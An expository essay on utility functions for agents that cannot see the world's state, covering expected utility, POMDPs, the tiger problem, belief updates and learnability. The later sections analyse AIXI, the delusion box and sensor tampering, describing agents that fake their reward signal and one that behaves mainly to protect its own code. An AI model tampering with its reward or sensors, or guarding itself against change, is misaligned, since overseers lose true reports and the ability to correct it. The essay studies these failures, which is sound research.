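# Utility functions for agents that cannot fully observe their environment

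## States, observations and utility: the basic model

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of a choice, and on the standard account a rational agent prefers the act with the highest expected utility. The textbook version assigns these numbers to complete descriptions of how things turn out, which no actual agent has. People, firms and robots learn about their surroundings through senses and instruments that err, forecast badly beyond some point, and reason with a short list of possibilities that leaves out most of the world. Whether a utility function still makes sense for such agents, and if so what it should be a function of, is a question partly for decision theory and partly for agent foundations, the study of what an idealised goal-directed agent is. Most of the discussion uses two formal models: expected-utility theory, which philosophers,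 statisticians and economists share, and the partially observable Markov decision process, which comes from operations research.

### Acts, states and expected utility

An act is something the agent can do. A state is a way the world might be, outside the agent's control and usually unknown to it. An outcome, or consequence, is what results when the agent performs a given act in a given state. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, illustrates the scheme with someone who wonders whether to live on a boat in the Caribbean for a year. The boat may or may not be seaworthy. A year aboard has a utility of 200 if it is and 20 if it is not, while staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. If the chance that the boat is seaworthy is one half, the expected utility of going is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which beats 100, so the person should go. In general, the expected utility of an act A is

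EU(A) = Σ p(S) · u(O),

where the sum runs over the states S, p(S) is the probability of a state, and u(O) is the utility of the outcome O that A has in that state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, theorists often take p as the agent's degree of belief, though nothing in the formalism rules out objective chances. For an agent that cannot see which state it is in, degree of belief is the natural reading.

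Utility numbers come from choices under risk. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, Bangkok then has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Any other zero point and positive unit would work equally well, as with temperature scales.

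Two representation theorems give this model a formal basis. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries with known probabilities satisfy four axioms if and only if the agent ranks the lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Leonard Savage (1954) proved that preferences among acts alone, if they satisfy a longer list of axioms, determine a unique probability function over states and a utility function over outcomes that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

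Savage's theory requires the modeller to describe outcomes in enough detail to capture everything that matters to the agent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shopper chooses between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. "I drink lemonade" is too coarse an outcome, because lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one. The outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather", with more detail if the company matters too. Thoma reports a general rule from the philosopher James Joyce that a description is still too coarse if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some circumstance present to the same outcome with it absent. Thoma admits that the boat example fails this test, since the sailor also cares about money. A description can still be complete for the purposes of the model if it omits details that don't matter to the agent, such as the position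 of every molecule in the harbour.

This theory already allows for ignorance of the state, since the formula applies even when the sailor does not know whether the boat is sound. But the table of acts and states does not represent time, so it cannot show the sailor tapping the hull, listening, and then deciding what to do.

### Choosing again and again without seeing the state

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward at step t by γ to the power t. (This is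 equivalent to counting every reward in full but having the process end at each step with probability 1 − γ.) The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent has what the paper calls "complete and perfect perceptual abilities", so it always knows its present state.

Their example of an agent without such abilities is a robot in a large office building. Sometimes it means to move and stays put. Sometimes a corridor looks like a corner. To model it they add observations to the Markov decision process and arrive at the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which has six parts:

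- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- a set of observations, the things the agent's sensors can report;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state;
- observation probabilities, which give the chance of each observation after a given action has led to a given state;
- a reward for each action in each state.

The agent's input is now the observation, and it can base its choices only on its history, the sequence of its actions and observations so far. The reward is still a function of the state and the action, and Kaelbling and colleagues state that the agent's goal "remains to maximize expected discounted future reward". A POMDP agent is therefore trying to maximise a quantity that depends on a state it cannot see.

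The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats the POMDP as expected-utility theory with simplifying assumptions. An outcome is a whole sequence of states. With 100 possible states and ten time steps, there are 100 to the power 10 such sequences, too many to rank one by one. If each state has the same reward whenever it occurs, and the utility of a sequence is the discounted sum of its states' rewards, then 100 numbers and a discount factor specify the entire utility function. These assumptions restrict what the agent can want. Someone who cares whether their life improves or declines, and not only about the total of its moments, does not satisfy them unless the states record enough of the past.

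Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the model with the tiger problem. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. It can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Listening slightly lowers its utility, and the agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time.

| | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for opening the left door | −100 | +10 |
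| Reward for opening the right door | +10 | −100 |
| Reward for listening | −1 | −1 |
| Chance that a listening agent hears the tiger on the left | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Once the agent opens a door, the problem restarts, with the tiger equally likely to be behind either door. If the agent has no idea where the tiger is, opening a door has an expected reward of (−100 + 10)/2 = −45, so it does better to listen, which has a reward of −1. How many times it should listen depends on how it combines what it has heard. The puzzle is still a standard test case, and *Convex Is Back* (2025) uses it with the same rewards to test a newer solution method.

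In the formal version, after the agent opens a door, its next observation is a roar from the left or the right with equal probability, whatever was behind the door. Its observations therefore don't show whether it has just gained 10 or lost 100, although in the story anyone would notice a tiger. The model separates reward from observation, so an agent can pursue a reward it never observes.

### Four limits that are easy to confuse

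Hidden states, imprecise instruments, poor forecasts and incomplete models all leave an agent uncertain, but they affect a utility function in different ways, and each can occur without the others.

In the standard tiger problem, the state is hidden from the agent while it listens. The agent knows that the tiger stays behind one of two doors, but it cannot see which one, and listening indicates the wrong door 15% of the time. *Convex Is Back* lets the accuracy of listening vary from 0.5 to 1. At 1, a single roar reveals the state, while at 0.5, listening provides no information.

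An instrument has finite precision when it cannot distinguish values that are very close together. A ruler marked in millimetres gives the same reading for many slightly different lengths, even if it is never wrong by more than a millimetre. A POMDP could represent this in its observation probabilities, as a special kind of hidden state, but it matters which kind of hidden state the agent faces. Kaelbling and colleagues contrast two kinds of uncertainty about a robot's position. Engineers usually picture an ellipsoid around a best estimate, but a robot might instead be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. In the ellipsoid case, the true position is probably close to the estimate, and the true utility is often close to the estimated utility. A robot that mistakes the seventh floor for the fourth may be wrong about everything that affects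 its utility.

An agent can also know the present state perfectly and still be unable to predict the next one. This is common in fully observed Markov decision processes, where the effects of actions may be highly uncertain. If the agent in front of the doors could see through them, it would always choose the right door, but it still couldn't predict where the tiger would be after the next reset. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* lists uncertain action effects and uncertain observation as separate features, and notes that many planning methods handle only the former or neither. Prediction can also fail without chance, because in some deterministic systems a tiny error about the present state grows until forecasts are useless.

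An incomplete list of states is a different kind of problem, because the POMDP assumes that the list is complete. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman's *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* presents methods for an agent that has "a complete model of the environment", and Cassandra acknowledges in a separate paper that it may be impossible to specify the dynamics fully for some domains. Suppose there are two tigers, one behind each door. The agent's model has no such state, so the agent gives it zero probability, and neither more listening nor better hearing will change that. The agent will attribute the conflicting roars to hearing errors. Savage recognized this difficulty and called the simplified problems that people actually solve "small worlds".

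### Coherence and fixed goals

An agent is coherent if its preferences at any one time satisfy the axioms of expected utility and it carries out the plan it judged best at the start. The second property is called dynamic consistency.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version has four axioms for preferences at a single time. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity means that for any option ranked between a worse and a better one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as it. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. An agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, B for C, and then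 pay a little to get A back, ending where it began but with less money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers do not think rationality requires completeness, and that most decision theorists ask only that an agent could complete its preferences without breaking the other axioms. The dispute has carried over to agent foundations, where one reader of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* objected that his arguments cover only transitivity and independence, while the theorem needs all four axioms.

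The axioms also can't be applied until someone settles which outcomes count as the same. Thoma shows that the cycle just described disappears if we split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The agent then has four options and ranks them consistently. If this were always allowed, no behaviour would be incoherent, so several philosophers have proposed rules to restrict it.

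Dynamic consistency is a separate requirement, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists among the optional features on which versions of the theory differ. For example, the agent before the doors might plan to listen three times and open the right-hand door if all three roars come from the left. It hears three roars from the left but refuses to open the door, though it has learnt nothing that its plan didn't provide for. Its preferences may satisfy every axiom at each moment, but they are inconsistent over time.

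An agent can be coherent in both respects without having a well-defined goal, meaning one that gives a determinate value to each outcome that can actually occur. For example, an agent could choose coherently between the two doors, open one, and find a stuffed tiger, for which its reward table has no entry. Conversely, the agent that abandoned its plan was incoherent even though its goal was well defined. The representation theorems do not settle whether a goal is well defined either. They guarantee that some utility function fits a coherent agent's preferences, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out, that function need not represent what the agent really desires.

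A fixed goal is a utility function that stays the same as the agent learns. The agent's choices can still change, because they depend on probabilities as well as utilities. If an inspection lowers the probability that the sailor's boat is seaworthy from 0.5 to 0.4, the expected utility of going falls from 110 to 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 20 = 92. The sailor should now stay at home, although none of the four utilities has changed. Staying at home is the better choice whenever the probability is below 4/9. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes an agent's intrinsic utilities, which attach to the things it ultimately cares about, from the utilities of everything else, which change with its beliefs.

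The time remaining can alter choices in the same way. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that an agent with a known number of steps left will generally act differently on the last step than it would with many still to come, although its rewards are the same throughout. Similarly, the agent at the doors may listen twice and then open one, using the same reward table for all three actions. The table gives no reward for knowing where the tiger is, but the agent gives up some reward to find out because the information helps it choose a door later. Its goal would change only if an entry in the table changed, for example if the agent came to mind the tiger less and the −100 became −20.

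## How an agent can maximise a utility it cannot see

The agent at the two doors never sees the tiger its reward depends on. It can still maximise its expected reward, because calculating an expectation requires only a probability for each hidden state, which the agent can work out from its history and its model. It then has to find the best plan given those probabilities. Exact methods exist for both tasks when the number of steps is finite, but the planning can take far more computation than any real agent has.

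### Turning a history into a belief

An agent that responds only to its latest observation will do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that it does somewhat better if it acts partly at random, since it then has some chance of acting correctly in each place, but to act well it needs a memory. The POMDP agent remembers a probability for every state. This distribution, b, is the agent's belief state, and b(s) is the probability of state s. If the agent remembered only its best guess about the state, it would act the same way whether that guess was 51% or 99% likely to be right, and it could not decide when to stop listening.

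Suppose the agent has belief b, takes action a and receives observation o. Let T(s, a, s′) be the probability that a leads from s to s′, and O(s′, a, o) the probability of observing o after a has led to s′. Before the observation arrives, the probability of the new state s′ is the sum of T(s, a, s′)b(s) over all the old states s. Bayes' theorem then multiplies this by the probability of o in s′ and rescales:

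b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The denominator is the numerator added up over every s′, which makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, of which the third is a goal. The goal looks distinctive and the other three squares look the same. A move east or west succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into a wall stays where it is. The agent starts with a probability of 1/3 on each ordinary square. After it moves east, the four probabilities are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. It does not see the goal, so it rules out the third square and divides the rest by 0.667, which gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, so it is now fairly confident that it is at the eastern end,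 even though it has seen only identical squares.

The history gets longer with every step, while the belief state always has one number per state. An agent that keeps only the belief state loses nothing that could help it choose an action. The argument appears in *Introduction*, a chapter on POMDPs, which defines an "information state" as any summary of the history from which the agent can calculate the expected immediate reward of each action and the probability of each value the summary might take next. The belief state qualifies because the agent can calculate the expected reward directly from b, the probability of each observation from b, T and O, and the belief that follows from the update formula.

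If two histories lead to the same belief, every action has the same expected reward after either one, so with one step left the best action and its value are the same. With two steps left, each action also leads to the same possible beliefs with the same chances, and the one-step case shows that those beliefs have the same values after either history. The argument repeats for any number of steps. Kaelbling and colleagues credit the result to Karl Johan Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965).

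The agent doesn't have to remember why it acted as it did, either. The probability of a history contains a factor for each past choice, equal to 1 if the agent's policy would have made that choice and 0 if not. The proof in *Introduction* shows that these factors cancel, because they appear in both the numerator and denominator of Bayes' theorem.

Some problems allow a still shorter summary. If the agent sees the state itself but with a delay, it needs only the last state it saw and its actions since then. If a machine wears out at random and only an inspection reveals its condition, the operator needs to know only the machine's condition after the last inspection and any repair, and how much time has passed since.

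### Putting rewards on beliefs

An agent always knows its own belief state. If we treat beliefs as the states of a new problem, that problem is an ordinary, fully observed Markov decision process. Its reward for taking action a with belief b is

ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) R(s, a),

the average of the original rewards, with each state weighted by its probability. A policy that is optimal for the new problem is also optimal for the POMDP.

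Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this reward looks strange, because the agent seems to be rewarded merely for believing it is in a good state. They answer that a correct model gives correct probabilities, so ρ equals the reward the agent will earn on average. An agent with a correct model also cannot expect listening alone to shift its beliefs about the present state in either direction on average. If it starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, listening is equally likely to move that belief to 0.85 or 0.15, which average to 0.5. The utility function still depends on the tiger's location and the door the agent opens, and the agent uses its beliefs only to estimate that utility.

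The new problem has infinitely many states, because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so the agent cannot list the best action for each. But the value of a belief has a simple shape when the number of remaining steps is finite. A complete plan for those steps specifies a first action, a next action for each observation that might follow, and so on to the end. If the true state is s, following plan p has some expected total reward V(p, s). Since the agent does not know s, the plan is worth Σ b(s)V(p, s) to it, which is a linear function of b. The agent wants the best plan, so the value of its belief is

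V(b) = max over p of Σ b(s) V(p, s).

On a graph, each plan is a straight line (or a plane, if there are more than two states), and V follows whichever is highest at each point. V is therefore a chain of straight segments that bends only upwards. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) established that the value function always has this piecewise linear and convex form, and used it to compute optimal policies. An algorithm can store the function as a finite list of plans and discard any plan that is never the highest. With two steps left in the tiger problem there are 27 plans, but only five are needed. If the agent goes on for ever with discounted rewards, the function is still convex but may have infinitely many segments.

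### The tiger problem, solved

Let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of 10b − 100(1 − b) = 110b − 100, while listening has a reward of −1 whatever the agent believes. If the agent compares only the next step, opening the right-hand door is better than listening when 110b − 100 > −1, or b > 0.90. By symmetry, the agent should open the left-hand door when b < 0.10.

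The update is easiest to follow in odds. A roar from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67, and a roar from the right divides them by the same amount. The agent therefore needs to track only how many more roars it has heard from one side than from the other, not their order or total number.

| Lead of roars from one side | Probability that the tiger is there | Expected reward for opening the other door |
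|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

After one roar, the agent is 85% sure where the tiger is, but it should still not open a door, because the penalty for meeting the tiger is ten times the reward for finding the prize. A second roar from the same side raises its confidence above the 90% needed to open the other door.

The comparison changes when the agent has more steps left. With two steps left, it never does better by opening a door first. If it opens a door, the tiger moves, the agent's belief returns to 0.5, and the best it can do with its last step is listen. If it listens first and then opens the same door regardless of what it hears, it gets the same expected total, and it can do better if it lets the roar change its decision. With three steps left and no idea where the tiger is, it can listen twice, open a door if the roars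 agree, and listen again if they don't. The roars agree with probability 0.745, so this plan has an expected total of −2 + 0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 × 1 = 2.72. Once a new round is worth that much, it makes sense to finish the present one, and Kaelbling and colleagues find that with four or more steps left, the optimal policy opens a door at once for some beliefs.

When the problem continues indefinitely with discounting, the optimal policy is to listen until the lead reaches two. An agent that faced the doors only once, with no discounting, should wait for a lead of three, which has an expected total of 5.2 after subtracting the penalty for listening, against 4.0 for a lead of two. In the repeated problem, the extra listening delays the next prize. A round lasts 5.2 steps on average with a lead of three and 3.7 with a lead of two, so the agent earns about 0.98 per step if it waits for three and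 1.08 if it waits for two.

If listening is only 65% accurate, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent should wait for a lead of five. A lead of four would already make it 92% sure, which is above the single-step threshold, but the extra certainty is worth the delay.

### Why free information never lowers expected utility

The convex value function has a consequence that decision theorists proved separately. Suppose an agent must choose an act a, with utility u(a, s) in state s, and can first make an observation that costs nothing. Let e stand for a possible result. If the agent chooses without looking, it can expect

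max over a of Σ p(e) [Σ p(s | e) u(a, s)],

where the outer sum runs over results and the inner one over states. This is just its ordinary expected utility, split up by what it would have seen. If it looks first and then chooses, it can expect

Σ p(e) · max over a of [Σ p(s | e) u(a, s)].

An agent that looks can ignore the result and act as it would have anyway, so its expected utility is at least as high as if it had not looked. It is higher if some result would lead the agent to a strictly better act. On a particular occasion, though, a misleading roar may still lead the agent to the tiger.

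The gain from an observation can be zero even when two observations together are valuable. Suppose the agent at the doors can hear some roars for free and then either open a door or walk away with nothing. One roar is worthless because the agent would still walk away after hearing it. Two roars are worth nearly 5, since they agree 74.5% of the time and opening a door is then worth 6.7. An agent that considered free roars one at a time and declined any that did not help by itself would miss this gain.

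*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) attributes the result to Savage (1954) and I. J. Good (1967). *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces it further back, to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. David Blackwell's work of the early 1950s compares instruments. If a worse instrument's reports are those of a better one with random noise added, no decision-maker of this kind should prefer the worse instrument at the same price. For example, an agent whose hearing is 85% accurate could reproduce the reports of one whose hearing is 65% accurate by reversing about 29% of what it hears at random, so it can always do at least as well.

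Good's proof assumes that the agent learns the result of its observation for certain. Graves extends the theorem to an agent that is unsure what it has observed, such as one with poor senses that thinks it probably heard a roar from the left. It is harder to drop the assumptions that the agent updates by Bayes' theorem and that observing does not alter the state the agent cares about, as it would if listening at the door woke the tiger. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* argues that the theorem's conclusion is false without such assumptions, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not hold for agents with imprecise probabilities.

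### What the agent has to know already

Every calculation so far assumes the agent has what Kaelbling and colleagues call a "complete and correct model" of the world's dynamics. The agent needs the list of states, a prior probability for each, and the correct transition and observation probabilities.

An error in the observation probabilities can greatly reduce the agent's expected reward. Suppose the agent believes that its hearing is 85% accurate when it is really 65% accurate. After hearing two more roars from one side than the other, it thinks the tiger is on that side with probability 0.97, and expects to gain 6.7 by opening the other door. The true probability is 0.78, and the true expected reward is about −15. The agent will keep making this mistake even though it reasons correctly from its model, because the model is wrong.

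The agent could guard against this by treating the accuracy of its own hearing as part of the hidden state. Two roars in a row agree 74.5% of the time if the accuracy is 0.85 and 54.5% of the time if it is 0.65, so the agent would gradually learn which is right. But it would need a prior over accuracies, and it would still be assuming that the errors are independent. *Introduction* makes that assumption explicitly and calls it critical. If an echo in the corridor causes both roars, the second gives the agent no new information. The agent should then keep its probability at 0.85, where opening the door is worth −6.5, but it will instead raise it to 0.97 and open the door.

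A mistaken prior is less serious, as long as it gives the truth some probability. The prior of the agent facing two tigers gave it none. An agent that starts out 90% sure that the tiger is on the right must hear three more roars from the left than from the right to pass the 0.90 threshold, while an unbiased agent needs only two more.

### What the agent has to compute

Even an agent with a perfect model must search a very large number of plans. In the tiger problem there are 27 plans for two steps, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. An algorithm can discard most of these early, but no known method avoids the growth in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-complete when the states are partly hidden. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited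 time, with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and are even less likely to have fast algorithms than the better-known NP-complete problems. Polynomial-time methods do exist for fully observed processes.

Finding a nearly optimal policy is still hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, fast algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a result within a constant factor or a constant amount of the optimum, and for some versions they cannot. Considering only policies with short descriptions makes the problem somewhat easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places this restricted problem in a class inside PSPACE, though it is still hard.

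When the horizon is unlimited, no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists whose probability of success exceeds a given threshold. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, and proved the same for policies whose discounted or undiscounted reward must exceed a threshold. This is compatible with the finding of Kaelbling and colleagues that a long enough finite horizon approximates the optimal discounted value as closely as one likes. An algorithm can compute that value to within any chosen margin, but if the true value equals the threshold, no margin is small enough to show whether the value exceeds it. Madani and colleagues also extend their result to approximation problems, but the extension cannot cover approximating a discounted value to within a fixed margin,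 because that is computable.

These results limit which plans an agent can find, but its goal is still well defined, because each plan has an expected utility and the agent can compare the plans it has thought of. Some problems are much easier than the worst case. In the repeated tiger problem, once someone has worked out the optimal policy, an agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is can follow it without calculating any probabilities. It only needs to track how many more times it has heard the tiger behind one door than behind the other.

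### Which models an agent can learn

An agent without a model might try to learn one from experience. For fully observed processes, theorists know roughly how much experience this takes. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys guarantees of the form "with high probability, the learned policy is within ε of optimal after N episodes". For a process with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the smallest N that suffices grows as SAH³/ε², apart from logarithmic factors.

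No comparable guarantee can hold for all POMDPs. Suppose, for example, that a combination lock opens after the right sequence of 20 presses on two buttons and gives no sign of progress before the last press. The hidden state records only how many presses the agent has made and whether they have all been correct. If the agent could see that state, it would learn at least one more press of the sequence from each failed attempt, so it would fail at most 20 times. Without seeing it, the agent can only try sequences one after another, and there are more than a million. A class of POMDPs that agents can learn efficiently has to exclude locks like this, for instance by requiring observations to carry enough information about the state along the way.

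*Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether unlimited data would reveal the model to an agent that knows its possible actions and observations but not the states, or even how many there are. The agent acts at random and records its actions and observations. From this record it estimates the probability of each sequence of past and future observations, given the actions, and arranges these probabilities in a large matrix. Under the paper's assumptions, which include that random actions can reach every state, the rank of that matrix equals the number of hidden states. Further algebra then recovers the transition and observation probabilities.

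Earlier methods of this type required every state to produce a different distribution of observations under each action. The tiger problem does not meet this requirement, because what the agent hears after opening a door is unrelated to where the tiger is. The method of Shaw and colleagues combines evidence from different actions, so it is enough that listening distinguishes the two states, and the method can recover the whole tiger problem.

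When no usable action distinguishes two states in this way, the method recovers the model only up to groups of states that look alike. Shaw and colleagues prove that, in general, no method that learns from such a record can do better. They construct two POMDPs with different transition probabilities that give every sequence of observations the same probability under every sequence of actions. If rewards depend on such a difference, an agent can never learn them from observation. Their positive result assumes unlimited data, so it does not bound how long learning takes.

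An agent can also learn a predictive state representation, which forecasts its observations without recovering any hidden states. It can then maximise a reward that was among the observations it learned to predict. But Shaw and colleagues note that if its designers later want it to pursue a different goal, it has to learn a new representation, because the old one has no underlying states they can attach new rewards to. If the model has explicit states, the designers only have to replace its reward table.

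## What the utility function takes as its input

An observation-based utility function takes the agent's history as its input, while a model-based one takes the hidden states of the agent's model. The two often lead to the same actions, but the actions can differ sharply when the agent can interfere with its own senses.

### AIXI and the delusion box

The best-known agent with an observation-based utility is AIXI, an idealised learner. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, assumes only that some computable process generates what the agent perceives. AIXI considers every program that might be this process and gives a program q that is n bits long the weight w(q) = 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. It discards the programs that do not reproduce its history. Everything it perceives has two parts, an ordinary observation and a number, the reward. AIXI follows the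 policy that maximises

Σ w(q) · R(q),

where the sum runs over the remaining programs and R(q) is the total reward that q would produce over the rest of the agent's life if the agent followed that policy. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly.

Unlike the agent in the tiger problem, AIXI perceives its reward, and its utility depends only on that reward. Hutter's reason is that people will eventually be the agent's environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

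This only works if the agent cannot tamper with the channel that carries the reward. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) examines what happens if it can. Their "delusion box" sits between the environment and the agent's senses. Each of the agent's actions includes a program d, and the agent perceives d(o) instead of the true observation o. At first d leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can rewrite it.

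A reward-maximising agent will have the box output the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. It may use the box even if it isn't certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects from leaving a real box alone. Using the box is worth at least P, because the agent gets 1 at every step if the box is real. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), which assumes the agent would get the full reward if there were no box. The agent will therefore start using the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.71 if r is 0.6.

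Ring and Orseau argue, though without full proofs, that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. An agent whose goal is to make certain observations would have the box produce them, and an agent that tries to predict its observations would have the box produce monotonous ones. Both would have to stop observing the real environment, whereas the reward-maximiser can replace only its reward and still observe everything else. A fourth agent, which wants to learn as much as possible about its environment, would not keep using the box, because the box hides the environment from it.

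In the next setup, the environment can alter the agent's code. In one specially constructed case, the reward-maximiser then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. With the box switched on, its reward is always 1, so the only remaining threat is a change to the agent itself.

### Tampering in a small case

Suppose an agent must either make an honest effort or tamper with a sensor. If it makes the effort, the world will be good with probability 0.6, and the sensor will accurately show whether it is. If it tampers, the world will be good with probability 0.1, and the sensor will read "good" either way. The agent knows all of this.

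If the agent's utility is 1 when the sensor reads "good" and 0 otherwise, honest effort has an expected utility of 0.6 and tampering has an expected utility of 1, so it tampers. If its utility is instead 1 when the world is good and 0 otherwise, honest effort still has an expected utility of 0.6 but tampering has only 0.1, so it makes the effort. Both agents have accurate beliefs about the world. The altered sensor reads "good" whether or not the world is good, so after seeing that reading, either agent would still give a good world a probability of 0.1. The first agent tampers knowing that this will probably leave the world bad, because its utility depends only on the sensor reading.

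This doesn't show that utility must take states as its input. The history includes the agent's actions as well as its observations, so a designer could assign 1 to the history "effort, good", 0 to "effort, bad" and 0.1 to "tamper, good". This utility is observation-based, yet it values the two acts at 0.6 and 0.1, just as the model-based utility does. As long as the model stays the same, any utility U(s) over states has a counterpart over histories,

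u(h) = Σ P(s | h) U(s),

which values a history at the expected utility of the states that might lie behind it.

A utility function over histories and one over states of the world can rank actions differently once the agent's model changes. Suppose the agent discovers that the world will be good with probability 0.7 if it tampers with its sensor, not 0.1 as it previously believed. An agent that cares about the world should now tamper, since it has no objection to a broken sensor as such. The utility function over histories still favours honest effort because it was calculated with the outdated 0.1.

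| Utility function | Honest effort | Tampering | Tampering after the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the sensor reads "good" | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 if the world is good | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Fixed values for whole histories | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

### Utility over the states of a learned model

Designers commonly define utility over the states of a model when they write the model themselves. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to do it for an agent that has to learn its model. The agent first finds the single model q that best explains its history h, which is the one that maximises P(h | q) · w(q), where w(q) again favours short models. It then computes

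u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z),

where z runs over the possible sequences of the model's internal states. This is the averaging formula from the small case, except that the agent applies it afresh whenever its model changes. Until the model is good enough, the agent follows a separate training utility that makes it explore.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains a true-or-false variable s, which takes a new random value every four steps. The agent observes s unless it overrides its sensor, in which case it observes a value of its own choosing. Its utility at each step is 1 if its previous action matched s and 0 otherwise. An agent that leaves the sensor alone can predict s on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent that keeps overriding the sensor loses track of s and averages 0.5, so the agent does better to leave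 the sensor alone. If its utility depended on matching the sensor reading instead, it could choose the reading to fit its action and get 1 every time.

The agent can find out that s and the reading are different things. If it overrides the sensor for a step or two and then stops, the reading returns to its earlier value, so something other than the reading must have stored that value.

Hibbard's agent protects its sensor only because it needs the information. He points out that in a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so its utility function gives it no reason to keep its sensor working. He relies on two examples and does not prove that a broad class of agents would avoid tampering.

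Hibbard proves that an agent whose utility function depends on the state of the world won't make its goal easier to reach by rewriting that function to depend on the sensor instead, provided that it rewrites itself only for a strict improvement and the environment cannot interfere with its program. The agent judges the rewrite by its current utility function. In the small case, changing its goal and then tampering would leave the world good with probability 0.1, so the agent values the whole plan at 0.1.

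### One model or all of them

The drawback of Hibbard's proposal is that the utility of a history depends on which model the agent infers from it. The designers do not know in advance what variables that model will have, so they have to write a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and rely on the agent to match it to something in the model.

His other example has a specification of this kind. The agent observes two true-or-false variables, which nearly always run through the same cycle of seven pairs of readings. Two variables have only four combinations, too few to track a position in a cycle of seven, so the agent infers a third variable that it never observes. Its utility depends on "the environment variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable fits. If there were two hidden variables, or none, the specification would fail. The match can also change as the agent learns,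 and a run of coincidences could lead it to a wrong model. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that the approach needs an accurate model, but replies that agents without one have simpler and more serious problems than tampering, just as he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

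Relying on the single most probable model is also risky. Suppose the agent in the small case gives probability 0.51 to a model in which tampering leaves the world good with probability 0.7, and 0.49 to a model in which tampering does so with probability 0.1. Honest effort has a 0.6 chance of success in both. If the agent considers only the more likely model, it tampers. But averaged over both models, tampering leaves the world good with probability 0.51 × 0.7 + 0.49 × 0.1 ≈ 0.41, which is less than 0.6, so the agent should make the honest effort.

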